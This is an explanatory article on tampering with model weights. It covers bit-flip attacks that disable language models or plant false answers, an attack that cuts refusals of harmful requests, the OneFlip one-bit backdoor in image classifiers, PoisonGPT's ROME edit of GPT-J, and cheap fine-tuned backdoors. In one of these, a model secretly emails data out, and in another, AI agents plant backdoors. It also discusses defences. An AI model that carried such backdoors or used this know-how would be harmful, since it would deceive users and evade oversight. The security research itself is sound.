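In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight, which they called a super weight, to zero. The model's perplexity rose about a thousandfold and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment at the positions Yu's team had published, and the perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Four other models also collapsed. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest spikes in the network's intermediate values on all 1,000 texts tested, so the weakness doesn't depend on what a user types. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the largest weights in five further models, with no measurable effect. Those models may have super weights elsewhere that can't be found by size alone.

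Spikes in a large language model's internal values explain much of why changing a few bits can disable it. Between layers, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has a handful of channels with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These spikes occur mostly at one token and barely change with the input. Later layers use them as a fixed reference when calculating how much attention each token should give the others, and removing them can make the model worse.

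*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these extreme values to one layer, from which they pass into later layers. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when the value of a single channel passes a threshold, a few columns of the down-projection weight matrix determine nearly all of the feed-forward block's output. A wrong number in one of those columns can therefore distort a value that the rest of the network depends on.

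The damaging bits in SBFA fit this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of them were in the down-projection matrix of one early layer. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix from the search, they still found 18 flips that could each disable the model, mostly in the down-projection of the preceding layer.

An extreme channel also magnifies errors in the weights it is multiplied by. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the layer's output changes by x × Δw, where x is the channel's value. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found a channel in OPT-125M, a small language model, that reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore changes the output at least 30 times as much there as in an ordinary channel. In Qwen2.5-7B, flipping one bit in a weight attached to a layer's most extreme channel raised perplexity from 6 to 428,000.

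A few sign flips can disable even a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Two flips in two experts disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that such models also rely heavily on a very small number of experts. Damage also spreads between tokens. In one test by Galil and colleagues, the reply was gibberish from the start, even though the model used a damaged expert only while reading the prompt and not for the first several words of the reply. They think later tokens picked up the corrupted values through attention.

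### Chosen flips and accidental ones

Liu and Chen also measured how often random faults cause catastrophic failure, which they defined as perplexity above 100. In each of 500 trials on an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, they flipped each bit of its main weight matrices with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity rose from its normal 25 to above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst. Most of the others stayed near normal. When they examined some of the failed trials, they found single bits that could cause the failure on their own.

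They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models, flipping between 0.9 million and 15.7 million random bits per trial. Three of the models failed in 0.1% or 0.2% of trials, and Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4%. If each failure came from a single critical bit, about one random flip in four million was catastrophic for OPT-125M and about one in 450 million for Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker who first searches for a critical bit needs to flip only that one.

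A stray particle that flips one bit of an 8-bit weight is very unlikely to break a language model. The danger is greater in 16-bit formats, where one bit in every 16 is a top exponent bit. When Galil and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy fell to 6%, whereas the model still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips. Servers with error-correcting code (ECC) memory would repair an isolated flip of either kind. Phones and other small devices often lack ECC, but they tend to run quantised models, which are less fragile.

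Rare, severe failures are easy to miss in testing. At a failure rate of 5.2%, an engineer who ran ten random-fault trials would have a 59% chance of seeing no failures. An average over many trials can also hide the few that ended in collapse.

### Damage that carries over to other models

Many developers build vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on published language models. Xiaomeng Wang and co-authors selected bits in three public language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models based on them, without searching again. All 64 bits picked with AttentionBreaker in Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of the vision-language models built on it. For Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 did so, depending on the vision-language model.

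An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the deployed model. Further training changes the values of the weights but usually leaves their arrangement intact, so a company that builds a private product on a public model may also inherit its weak spots. The attacker would still have to know which public model the company used and find a way to flip the chosen bit in memory, which *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* does not address.

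Gemma-2-2B and the models built on it were more resistant. None of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits lowered their accuracy by even a tenth, but progressive bit search found five or six bits that halved the accuracy of the vision-language models. The four researchers suspect that Gemma has less extreme channels, but they haven't tested this.

Many of the damaged models gave the same output, often a line break or a blank, to more than half of all questions. An operator could notice this repetition even when accuracy looks normal. At least 14 of the 64 bits that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B made one answer dominate while lowering accuracy by less than a tenth.

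### Wrong answers in fluent prose

Some attacks aim to raise running costs rather than reduce accuracy. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four bit flips made over 90% of prompts produce answers of the maximum permitted length, and the operator has to pay for the extra computing. Users would soon notice such long answers, just as they would notice gibberish.

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for bit flips that make a model's answers wrong but keep them readable. They lowered the probability of the words that carry the content of a correct answer, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas", and penalised any rise in perplexity. They left grammatical words like "the" and "of" out of the target, so sentences kept their structure. Raising the model's error on ordinary text doesn't achieve this, because perplexity rises with that error and the text becomes incoherent.

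SilentStriker flipped 50 bits in an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B and cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the model's answers at 63 out of 100, compared with 66 before the attack. AttentionBreaker reduced both accuracy and naturalness to zero. When asked for the tallest mountain, the model altered by SilentStriker named Mauna Kea in Hawaii, a defensible answer if height is measured from the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water, it gave a rambling answer that included "something like 0.7C or 1.2C".

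That second answer would not fool many people. The judge had instructions to be lenient and to ignore whether the text was true or coherent, so the naturalness scores overstate how natural the output seems. Perplexity on a standard text tripled, from 19.5 to 60.4. A reader might take the answers for an ordinary chatbot's mistakes, but an operator who regularly measured perplexity on the same text would see the increase.

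TFL, the attack that made a model name William Henry Harrison as the first US president, is more selective. Guo and colleagues ranked flips much as in SBFA, then chose among the best by weighing progress towards the false answer against harm to answers on unrelated questions. In the main tests they flipped bits only in the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens. To plant two false answers, about the first president and the highest mountain, they needed three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried making the flips with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory.

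Planting a plausible falsehood took far fewer bit flips than planting an absurd one. One flip made Qwen3-8B name Harrison, while "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took eight. A model already gives fairly high scores to the names of other presidents, so the attacker only has to raise one of them to first place. Planting two unrelated answers took 32 flips and did more harm to the model's other abilities.

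Even planting plausible answers had side effects. After the attack, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 48% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 36%, compared with the 71% and 75% that Xu and colleagues had measured for the unaltered models. The two teams probably ran their tests slightly differently, since the altered Qwen3-8B did better at mathematics than the unaltered one, but that is unlikely to explain such a large loss. A tester who asked enough factual questions would notice that something was wrong, but might not find the planted answers.

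Bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called PrisonBreak, in which three flips reduced Llama-2-7B's refusals of harmful requests by 86% while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

### Spreading out the extreme values

One possible defence is to guard only the most dangerous bits. Galil and colleagues found that protecting a small share of the sign bits made models much more resistant to their attack. But the 18 other flips in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that an attacker could often target unprotected bits instead.

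Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness, reduces the harm a bit flip can do by spreading extreme values over many channels before they are multiplied by the weights. The basic step replaces two channel values, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If a is 6 and b is 0, both become about 4.2. Each further round doubles the number of channels that share the value and divides each share by √2. After nine rounds, 512 channels carry about 0.27 each, not much more than an ordinary channel carries in OPT-125M.

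To keep the layer's output the same, the defence applies a matching change to the weights once, before the model goes into service. In matrix form:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

X holds the channel values, W the weights and Q the mixing steps. Multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ has no net effect, so the two changes cancel out apart from small rounding errors. A flipped bit in one of the new weights is multiplied by a moderate value instead of an extreme one. Less extreme channels go through fewer rounds of mixing, which saves time.

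Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search against eight models with and without the defence, running a new search each time. Perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips without the defence. With it, OPT-125M passed that threshold at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, and the other six models were still below it after 100 flips. None of the four models in the larger random-fault experiment failed in 1,000 trials with the defence on. On an H200 graphics card, the defence made models 5% to 14% slower at processing a prompt and 0.5% to 10% slower at generating each token, and it added less than 0.6% to their storage.

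Much of the benefit seems to come simply from mixing channels. QuaRot, an earlier method that mixes them to make quantisation more accurate, did about as well as Liu and Chen's version on the five models with at least a billion weights. Liu and Chen's version lasted longer on the three smaller models and processed prompts faster.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Recreating three known single-bit failures in the defended models took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit flips. They acknowledge that a different attack might need fewer.

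The defence covers only the 8-bit weight matrices, not the scales, the table that turns tokens into numbers, or the normalisation layers, which keep values within a workable range and usually stay in 16 bits. An attacker may prefer to target these unprotected parts. In the SBFA tests on MMLU, Gemma3-12B withstood four flips when the attacker could change only its 8-bit weights, but a single flip disabled it when the attacker could also change its 16-bit numbers.

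## One flipped bit that plants a backdoor in an image classifier

In August 2025, researchers at George Mason University presented OneFlip, an attack that flips one bit and leaves a classifier's ordinary answers almost unchanged. The altered classifier puts images containing a certain faint pattern, the trigger, into a class the attacker chose. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on four image collections, each with a different network. The trigger worked on more than 99% of test images in every case, and average accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percentage points.

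### One weight between a feature and a class

Each neuron just before a classifier's last layer responds to a feature of the picture, such as a red rim or a diagonal edge. The last layer has a weight for each feature and class that sets how much the feature counts towards that class. Raising that weight changes only that class's score, by an amount that depends on how active the feature is. If the feature is almost inactive in ordinary pictures, few of the classifier's answers change.

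OneFlip flips a bit to raise one of these weights and uses a trigger to make the feature that weight multiplies very active. Suppose a small traffic-sign classifier has two features and two classes. The "stop" class has a weight of 0.3 for the first feature and 0.9 for the second, while "speed limit" has weights of 0.75 and 0.2. In an ordinary photograph of a stop sign, the first feature has a value of 0.1 and the second a value of 4. The trigger raises the first feature to 5, and the bit flip raises the 0.75 weight to 1.5.

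| Photograph of a stop sign | Score of "stop" | Score of "speed limit" before the flip | Score of "speed limit" after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.63 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| With the trigger | 5.1 | 4.55 | 8.3 |

The classifier misreads the sign only when the flip and the trigger are both present. The trigger raises both scores, so the outcome depends on the difference between the two classes' weights for the first feature. If a is the value of that feature and w is its weight for "speed limit", the classifier answers "speed limit" when

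a × (w − 0.3) > 2.8

The 2.8 is how far the second feature puts "stop" ahead. Before the flip, a has to exceed about 6.2. After the flip, 2.3 is enough, so the attacker can use a much weaker trigger, which is harder to see.

### How far to raise the weight

A larger weight would allow an even weaker trigger, but it would also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. With a weight of 40 in the example, the classifier would give "speed limit" a score of 4.8 on the ordinary photograph and misread the sign without any trigger.

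Li and colleagues measured this trade-off in a ResNet-18. They replaced each of the 5,120 weights in its last layer, one at a time, with values from 1 to 40, and set the feature that the weight multiplies to 2 to imitate a trigger. Many of the weights gave a high attack success rate with hardly any loss of accuracy at values up to 30, but far fewer did at 40.

A weight of 10 would therefore suit an attacker well, but a single flip can rarely produce one. The models in these tests use FP32, a 32-bit floating-point format that adds 127 to each exponent and stores the result in eight bits. The weight 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the last of these bits makes the stored exponent 127 and the weight 1.5, while flipping the first makes the weight about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would ruin the classifier. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and a flip in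 a typical one gives either a value below 2 or an enormous one.

The group therefore looked for positive weights that one flip would raise to between 1 and 2. A weight of 0.3 qualifies because one flip multiplies it by 4, giving 1.2, but a weight of 0.2 doesn't because flipping one exponent bit can only raise it to 0.4, 0.8 or an enormous number. Since the raised weight is still modest, the trigger must produce a large feature value. A weight of 1.5 and a feature value of 10 add 15 to the score, the same as a weight of 10 and a feature value of 1.5.

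### Fitting a trigger to the weight

Many earlier attacks started with a trigger and then searched for bits to flip. But a trigger chosen in advance may not activate the one feature that matters, so OneFlip picks the weight first and then computes a trigger for it. The trigger changes an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern shows at each pixel. Where m is 0.1, the pixel keeps 90% of its original colour. The computation leaves the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the chosen feature more active. It also penalises the total size of the mask. A heavier penalty makes the trigger fainter but also less effective.

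The attacker needs a copy of the model and some ordinary images, 1,024 in these tests, but none of the training data. On an H100 graphics card, the preparation took 24 minutes for the quickest model and three days for the slowest. The attacker can do all of this preparation before accessing the victim's machine.

### Results on four image collections

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The ImageNet model was a vision transformer, which uses the attention mechanism found in language models. In the table, a weight is suitable if a single flip can raise it to between 1 and 2.

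| Images and network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate (%) | Suitable weights in the last layer | Fewest for any one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45 | 0.01 | 99.96 | 789 of 5,120 | 69 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 90.85 | 0.16 | 99.35 | 1,618 of 22,016 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96 | 0.05 | 99.93 | 6,898 of 51,200 | 51 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07 | 0.003 | 99.33 | 57,574 of 768,000 | 30 |

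Every class had at least 27 suitable weights, so an attacker can aim for almost any wrong answer. The group discarded those that noticeably lowered accuracy on the 1,024 images when flipped, and the attack then keeps only weights whose trigger works on all of those images. The success rates therefore describe selected weights, which are also the ones a real attacker would use.

The first two networks were not especially accurate for their tasks, but better versions, with accuracies of 94% and 96%, were just as easy to attack.

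Li and colleagues also tested the flip and the trigger separately. On CIFAR-10, the flip alone put 10.2% of images in the target class, which is about the share that belongs there. The trigger alone put 14.3% there on CIFAR-10 and 0.65% on ImageNet. They then computed patterns meant to fool the unaltered networks, and these worked on only 29% to 56% of images.

### Earlier backdoors needed several flips

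TBT, the first attack to plant a backdoor through bit flips, appeared in 2020 and needed 84 of them in a ResNet-20, a small classifier with 8-bit weights. ProFlip reduced the number to 12 a year later. Both assumed that the attacker could flip any bit, which real memory doesn't allow.

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, calculated how each extra flip in a page of memory lowers the attacker's chance of finding a suitable place for it. A computer allocates memory in pages of 32,768 bits, and the attacker has to move the page of weights to a place where a weak cell lines up with each target bit. Their main example was 128 megabytes of memory, or 32,768 pages, with an average of 34 weak cells per page. About 34 of those pages would fit a single target bit, so the attacker is almost certain to find one. The chance falls to 3% for two target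 bits in the same page and to 0.003% for three. They therefore designed a backdoor with at most one flip per page. It took ten flips in a ResNet-20, which they made with Rowhammer on real hardware. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the model's accuracy was about 90%.

*One-bit Flip is All You Need*, by Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), had already reduced the number of flipped bits to one, but that attack requires influence over the model's training, and the flip changes the answer for only one chosen image. OneFlip works on a model that somebody else trained and on any image with the trigger.

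Most earlier backdoors targeted quantised models, while OneFlip targeted full-precision ones. Three of OneFlip's creators soon developed SoleFlip, which plants a backdoor in a quantised model with one flip. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 98.9% for SoleFlip, with no average loss of accuracy.

### Unwanted flips on real memory chips

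Memory with more weak cells can make a precise backdoor harder to plant, because hammering can flip every weak cell in the neighbouring rows, including cells that hold other weights. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated OneFlip on three DDR4 main-memory modules from different manufacturers and counted all the flips. On the module with the fewest weak cells, the attack on a ResNet-20 still worked well. On the module with the most, the attack success rate was 67% and accuracy fell from 90% to 64%, a drop an operator would notice. A VGG-16 did worse, with accuracy falling from 93% to between 53% and 75% across the three modules.

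This is the most serious evidence against OneFlip's near-perfect figures, though the comparison may be somewhat harsh. Roy and colleagues used the same trigger size and position for every attack and kept hammering until each page's full set of flips appeared. An attacker who stopped sooner, or chose a page with few other weak cells, might do better.

Their own attack, ROBBIN, accounts for the unwanted flips by trying the model's pages in different places in memory and keeping the placements where all the flips together strengthen the backdoor without doing too much harm. On all three modules it reached an attack success rate of about 90%, with accuracy above 83%. This backdoor is more reliable than OneFlip on real chips but easier to notice, since the ResNet-20 lost about five points of accuracy. Much of the attack's success also came from the trigger itself, a visible patch in the corner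 of the image, which fooled the unaltered ResNet-20 on 49% of images with full-precision weights and 62% with 8-bit weights.

A later version attacks models that run on a processor's built-in graphics unit, which shares main memory with the rest of the computer. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 88.9% and an accuracy of 86.3%, both averaged across six models. The attacker pauses the victim's program twice, first to move its weights onto weak memory cells and then to hammer the rows beside them. Linux normally lets a program pause only processes belonging to the same user, so the attacker would need more access than a stranger on a shared machine has.

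### Retraining and other defences

When a company retrains its model, the weights change and the attacker's copy becomes outdated. Li and colleagues retrained each model for five more passes through its training data, then attacked it again with the old triggers. This time they also tried flipping the other exponent bits of each chosen weight, except the top one. The average attack success rate fell to 13% on CIFAR-10 and to between 1% and 5% on the other datasets, but the best combination of bit and trigger still reached about 99% or more on each.

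They conclude that retraining doesn't remove the threat, which is true for an attacker who can tell which combination works. An attacker without the new weights would have to flip bits one at a time in the running model and submit test images after each flip, and the failed flips could make the damage visible.

Many backdoor detectors examine a model before it goes into service. Neural Cleanse, for example, computes the smallest pattern that would push images into each class and looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. OneFlip can plant its backdoor after such a check, and reloading the model from disk for a new inspection removes the flipped bit. In SoleFlip's tests of Neural Cleanse on altered models, the pattern for the target class looked no different from the others.

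Checking the weights in memory is more likely to work. OneFlip always leaves a weight above 1 in a layer where most weights are smaller, so the altered weight may stand out. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, built a scanner that examines only the last layer and takes about a millisecond per model. It caught 97% of the backdoored models in a collection that included some made with bit flips, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones. Li and colleagues object that an attacker can flip the bit between two checks and that frequent checks use processor time, though millisecond checks may use little. They also concede that a filter on incoming images might catch the trigger, though a fainter trigger could help an attacker evade it.

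Roy and colleagues suggest keeping weights out of memory pages with known weak cells. Doing so reduced ROBBIN's attack success rate to what the patch achieves alone, but such pages made up 7% to 61% of the memory on their three modules.

### How practical the attack is

Li and colleagues wrote that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their weights secret and the attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the model. Zeng, the group's leader, later told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources who has the weights and can run such a program. In SecurityWeek's view, ordinary criminals would prefer easier and more profitable attacks, but a state might be interested. TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* called the research more theoretical than practical.

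Secrecy doesn't protect a company that uses a published model unchanged. Finding a suitable weak cell is probably not the main difficulty, because an attacker with dozens of weights to choose from has a good chance of matching one to a cell. The group found 22,918 weak cells on two ordinary desktop computers. About half of these cells turn a 0 into a 1, as OneFlip requires, and the same cells still flipped after a restart. But error-correcting memory would repair a single flip, and the unwanted flips remain a problem.

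An attacker with full write access to a graphics card's memory, which *GPUBreach* gained in 2026, avoids these difficulties. They could set the weight to 10, a value that no single bit flip can produce from a typical weight, and use a weaker trigger.

The trigger may be the hardest part of the attack to use outside a laboratory. Li and colleagues blended theirs into image files, so every pixel reached the classifier exactly as intended. Somebody who wanted a car to misread a stop sign would have to put the pattern on the sign, where distance, viewing angle and changing light could all weaken it. SecurityWeek gave the example of a face-recognition system that takes anyone in a certain type of glasses for the company's chief executive. Because OneFlip computes its trigger from the chosen weight, the attacker would have to print the computed pattern on the frames, and the camera might not capture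 it accurately. An online service that accepts uploaded pictures is an easier target, because the attacker can add the trigger directly to the file.

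## A published language model altered to state a false fact

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered a published language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but seemed normal otherwise. They worked for Mithril Security, a company about to launch a tool for certifying where models come from. They changed this one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. Then they uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

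The false fact was part of the checkpoint, unlike a bit flipped in memory, so every download contained it and the attacker never needed access to a victim's machine. Huynh and Hardouin described a hypothetical school that wants a history chatbot, downloads the altered copy of GPT-J and gives its pupils access to it.

They also asked whether a hub could catch such a model by testing uploads. The original and altered models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about recognising hateful statements, so a hub that screened uploads this way would have let both through. This result can't support their claim that the model stayed accurate on every other prompt, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history, and the score would barely change even if the edit had damaged that knowledge.

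After more than 40 downloads, Hugging Face disabled the upload for breaking its rules on deceptive content, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). It acted because Mithril had publicly admitted the model was malicious, not because a check had found the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it were probably researchers who knew about the edit. The page had warned that it didn't belong to the real EleutherAI but didn't mention Gagarin. Hugging Face's spokeswoman called Mithril's framing an advertisement for its product, but agreed that existing ways of examining models can miss important behaviour.

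The weakest part of the attack was its disguise, a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the correct name, so a victim had to mistype it or fail to notice the missing letter.

### Where a model looks up a fact

The editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), came from research into where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, complete a thousand factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle. They then scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They scrambled it again, this time restoring one internal state at a time to its undamaged value.

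Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which consists of two weight matrices with a simple function between them, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for its attention mechanism.

Meng and colleagues concluded that such a block works as a lookup table. The first matrix turns the subject's name into a list of numbers, the key. The second matrix turns the key into another list, the value, which holds what the model has learned about the subject, and later layers carry that information to the place where the answer is due. If this is right, an editor can change a fact by changing what the second matrix returns for one key:

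Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the second matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the same matrix after it.
- k is the subject's key, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
- v is the new value, chosen so that the model gives the new answer but still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
- C describes which keys are common. It is the sum of each key multiplied by its own transpose, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text.
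- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that Ŵk comes out as exactly v.

The vector C⁻¹k picks out what distinguishes this subject's key from the common ones. Multiplying the column Λ by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ gives a matrix, called an outer product, whose rows are all multiples of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

Suppose a tiny model knows the colours of two fruits. The key for "lemon" is (1, 0) and the key for "banana" is (1, 1). Each value has two numbers, the support for "yellow" and the support for "blue". With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the original weights are

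W = [4 0; 1 1]

so a lemon returns (4, 1), a banana returns (4, 2), and both are yellow. An editor who wants blue lemons sets v to (1, 4). The two keys give C = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2], so C⁻¹k is (1, −1). Multiplied by the lemon's key, this row gives 1, and multiplied by the banana's key it gives 0, so the edit will affect only the lemon. Λ is (1, 4) − (4, 1) = (−3, 3), divided by 1. The outer product is [−3 3; 3 −3], and adding it to W gives

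Ŵ = [1 3; 4 −2]

The table also includes a grapefruit, which the editor forgot to count in C.

| Fruit | Key | Yellow and blue before | Yellow and blue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (1, 0) | 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Banana | (1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Grapefruit | (1, 0.2) | 4 and 1.2 | 1.6 and 3.6 |

The lemon is now blue and the banana hasn't changed, although their keys overlap. The grapefruit has also turned blue because its key is close to the lemon's and nothing in C protected it. Keys in a real layer have thousands of numbers, which makes subjects much easier to tell apart, but similar subjects still tend to have similar keys.

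ROME alters nearly every weight in one matrix, most of them slightly, whereas the bit-flip attack OneFlip alters a single weight in the whole network. Someone with write access to the model file has no reason to limit the number of changes.

### How well an edit holds up

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 false statements in GPT-J, the model that Mithril later altered, and compared it with other ways of inserting a fact. The table gives percentages, and its last column covers related subjects for which the old answer is still true. For example, if an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

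| Method | New answer beats the old one | The same, with the question reworded | Old answer still wins for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but spoiled most of its answers about related subjects. Limiting the size of each change protected those answers, but the model often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both measures, but it still lowered the score on related subjects by about four points, so the edit was less precise than Huynh and Hardouin suggested.

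The scoring is also generous, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would have written something else. On the edited sentence, the new answer led the old one in probability by 99 percentage points on average, but on reworded questions the lead fell to 74. Somebody who asks in an unusual way therefore has a better chance of getting the truth. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited versions of GPT-2 XL and found text from the ROME versions more consistent with the false fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

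An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that models store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Mithril attached its false fact to the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", so the model would probably still have answered correctly if asked what Neil Armstrong did in 1969. A teacher could have found the contradiction by asking both questions, but only if they already doubted the model's answer about the moon landing.

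Repeated edits interfere with one another, because the formula guarantees the result only for the key it has just changed. Suppose the editor notices the blue grapefruit and uses ROME again, with the same C, to restore its original value. The grapefruit returns to 4 and 1.2, but the lemon moves to about 3.8 and 1.2 and is yellow again, which undoes the first edit. Larger matrices reduce the interference from each edit, but it can add up over many edits. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a method for changing single facts, and some of them developed a separate method for changing many at once.

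Most of these figures come from old models, and some later work still uses these models. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME and other editing methods to moral judgements instead of facts, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7B. The closest evidence for newer models comes from the TFL attack, which planted false answers by flipping bits and left Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B much worse at general knowledge. ROME would probably do less harm because it can set weights to any value, while a bit flip can change a weight to only a few values.

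Editing weights directly also requires less expertise than it did in 2023. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a news classifier was one example. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports another, in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook asked two of Anthropic's models to plant backdoors in five small models that read images and text. The agents chose which weights to edit and designed the trigger themselves, without any training. They changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the best ones worked every time.

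### Backdoors for under 100 dollars

Fine-tuning is an imprecise way to change one fact, but it suits an attacker who wants to give a model a general habit, such as writing insecure code. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear gave an open-weight model that habit in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, reports that she first trained the model to write code in a different style, as a harmless test. The model kept using the new style even when she told it to return to the old one.

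She then needed only ten training examples to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the machine running it. The flaw also appeared in responses to new requests and in subject areas the examples hadn't covered. She found larger models easier to corrupt than small ones.

Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger and gives no success rate. A model that regularly writes the same flaw into code is easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered, since an ordinary code review might find the flaw. The demonstration is better evidence that the attack takes few resources than that it would escape detection.

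Other experiments limited the harmful behaviour to narrower circumstances. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher working alone altered several open-weight models, each with one graphics card and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but added a potentially malicious piece of code whenever the task was to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the subject of the work is the trigger, the attacker doesn't have to insert a secret word into the prompt, and a company that doesn't work on the kernel could test the model for months without seeing the fault.

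Antipov also reports that David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through its email tool without telling the user. An earlier experiment, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, produced a coding model that added a malicious script to web pages. The training took half an hour on an RTX A6000, the same kind of card that *GPUHammer* attacked.

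Older checkpoint formats could contain code that ran as soon as somebody opened the file, and attackers uploaded such files to public hubs. Hubs responded with scanners and with safetensors, a format that holds only data. A backdoored model can still be a valid safetensors file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these measures stop code from running when a file loads but do not address behaviour stored in the weights.

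Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published just before Paxton-Fear's experiment, found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only modestly reassuring, because Semgrep also argues that nobody has a reliable way to detect such poisoning. Semgrep has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security tools, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes Paxton-Fear as one of Semgrep's security advocates.

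### Why people download altered models

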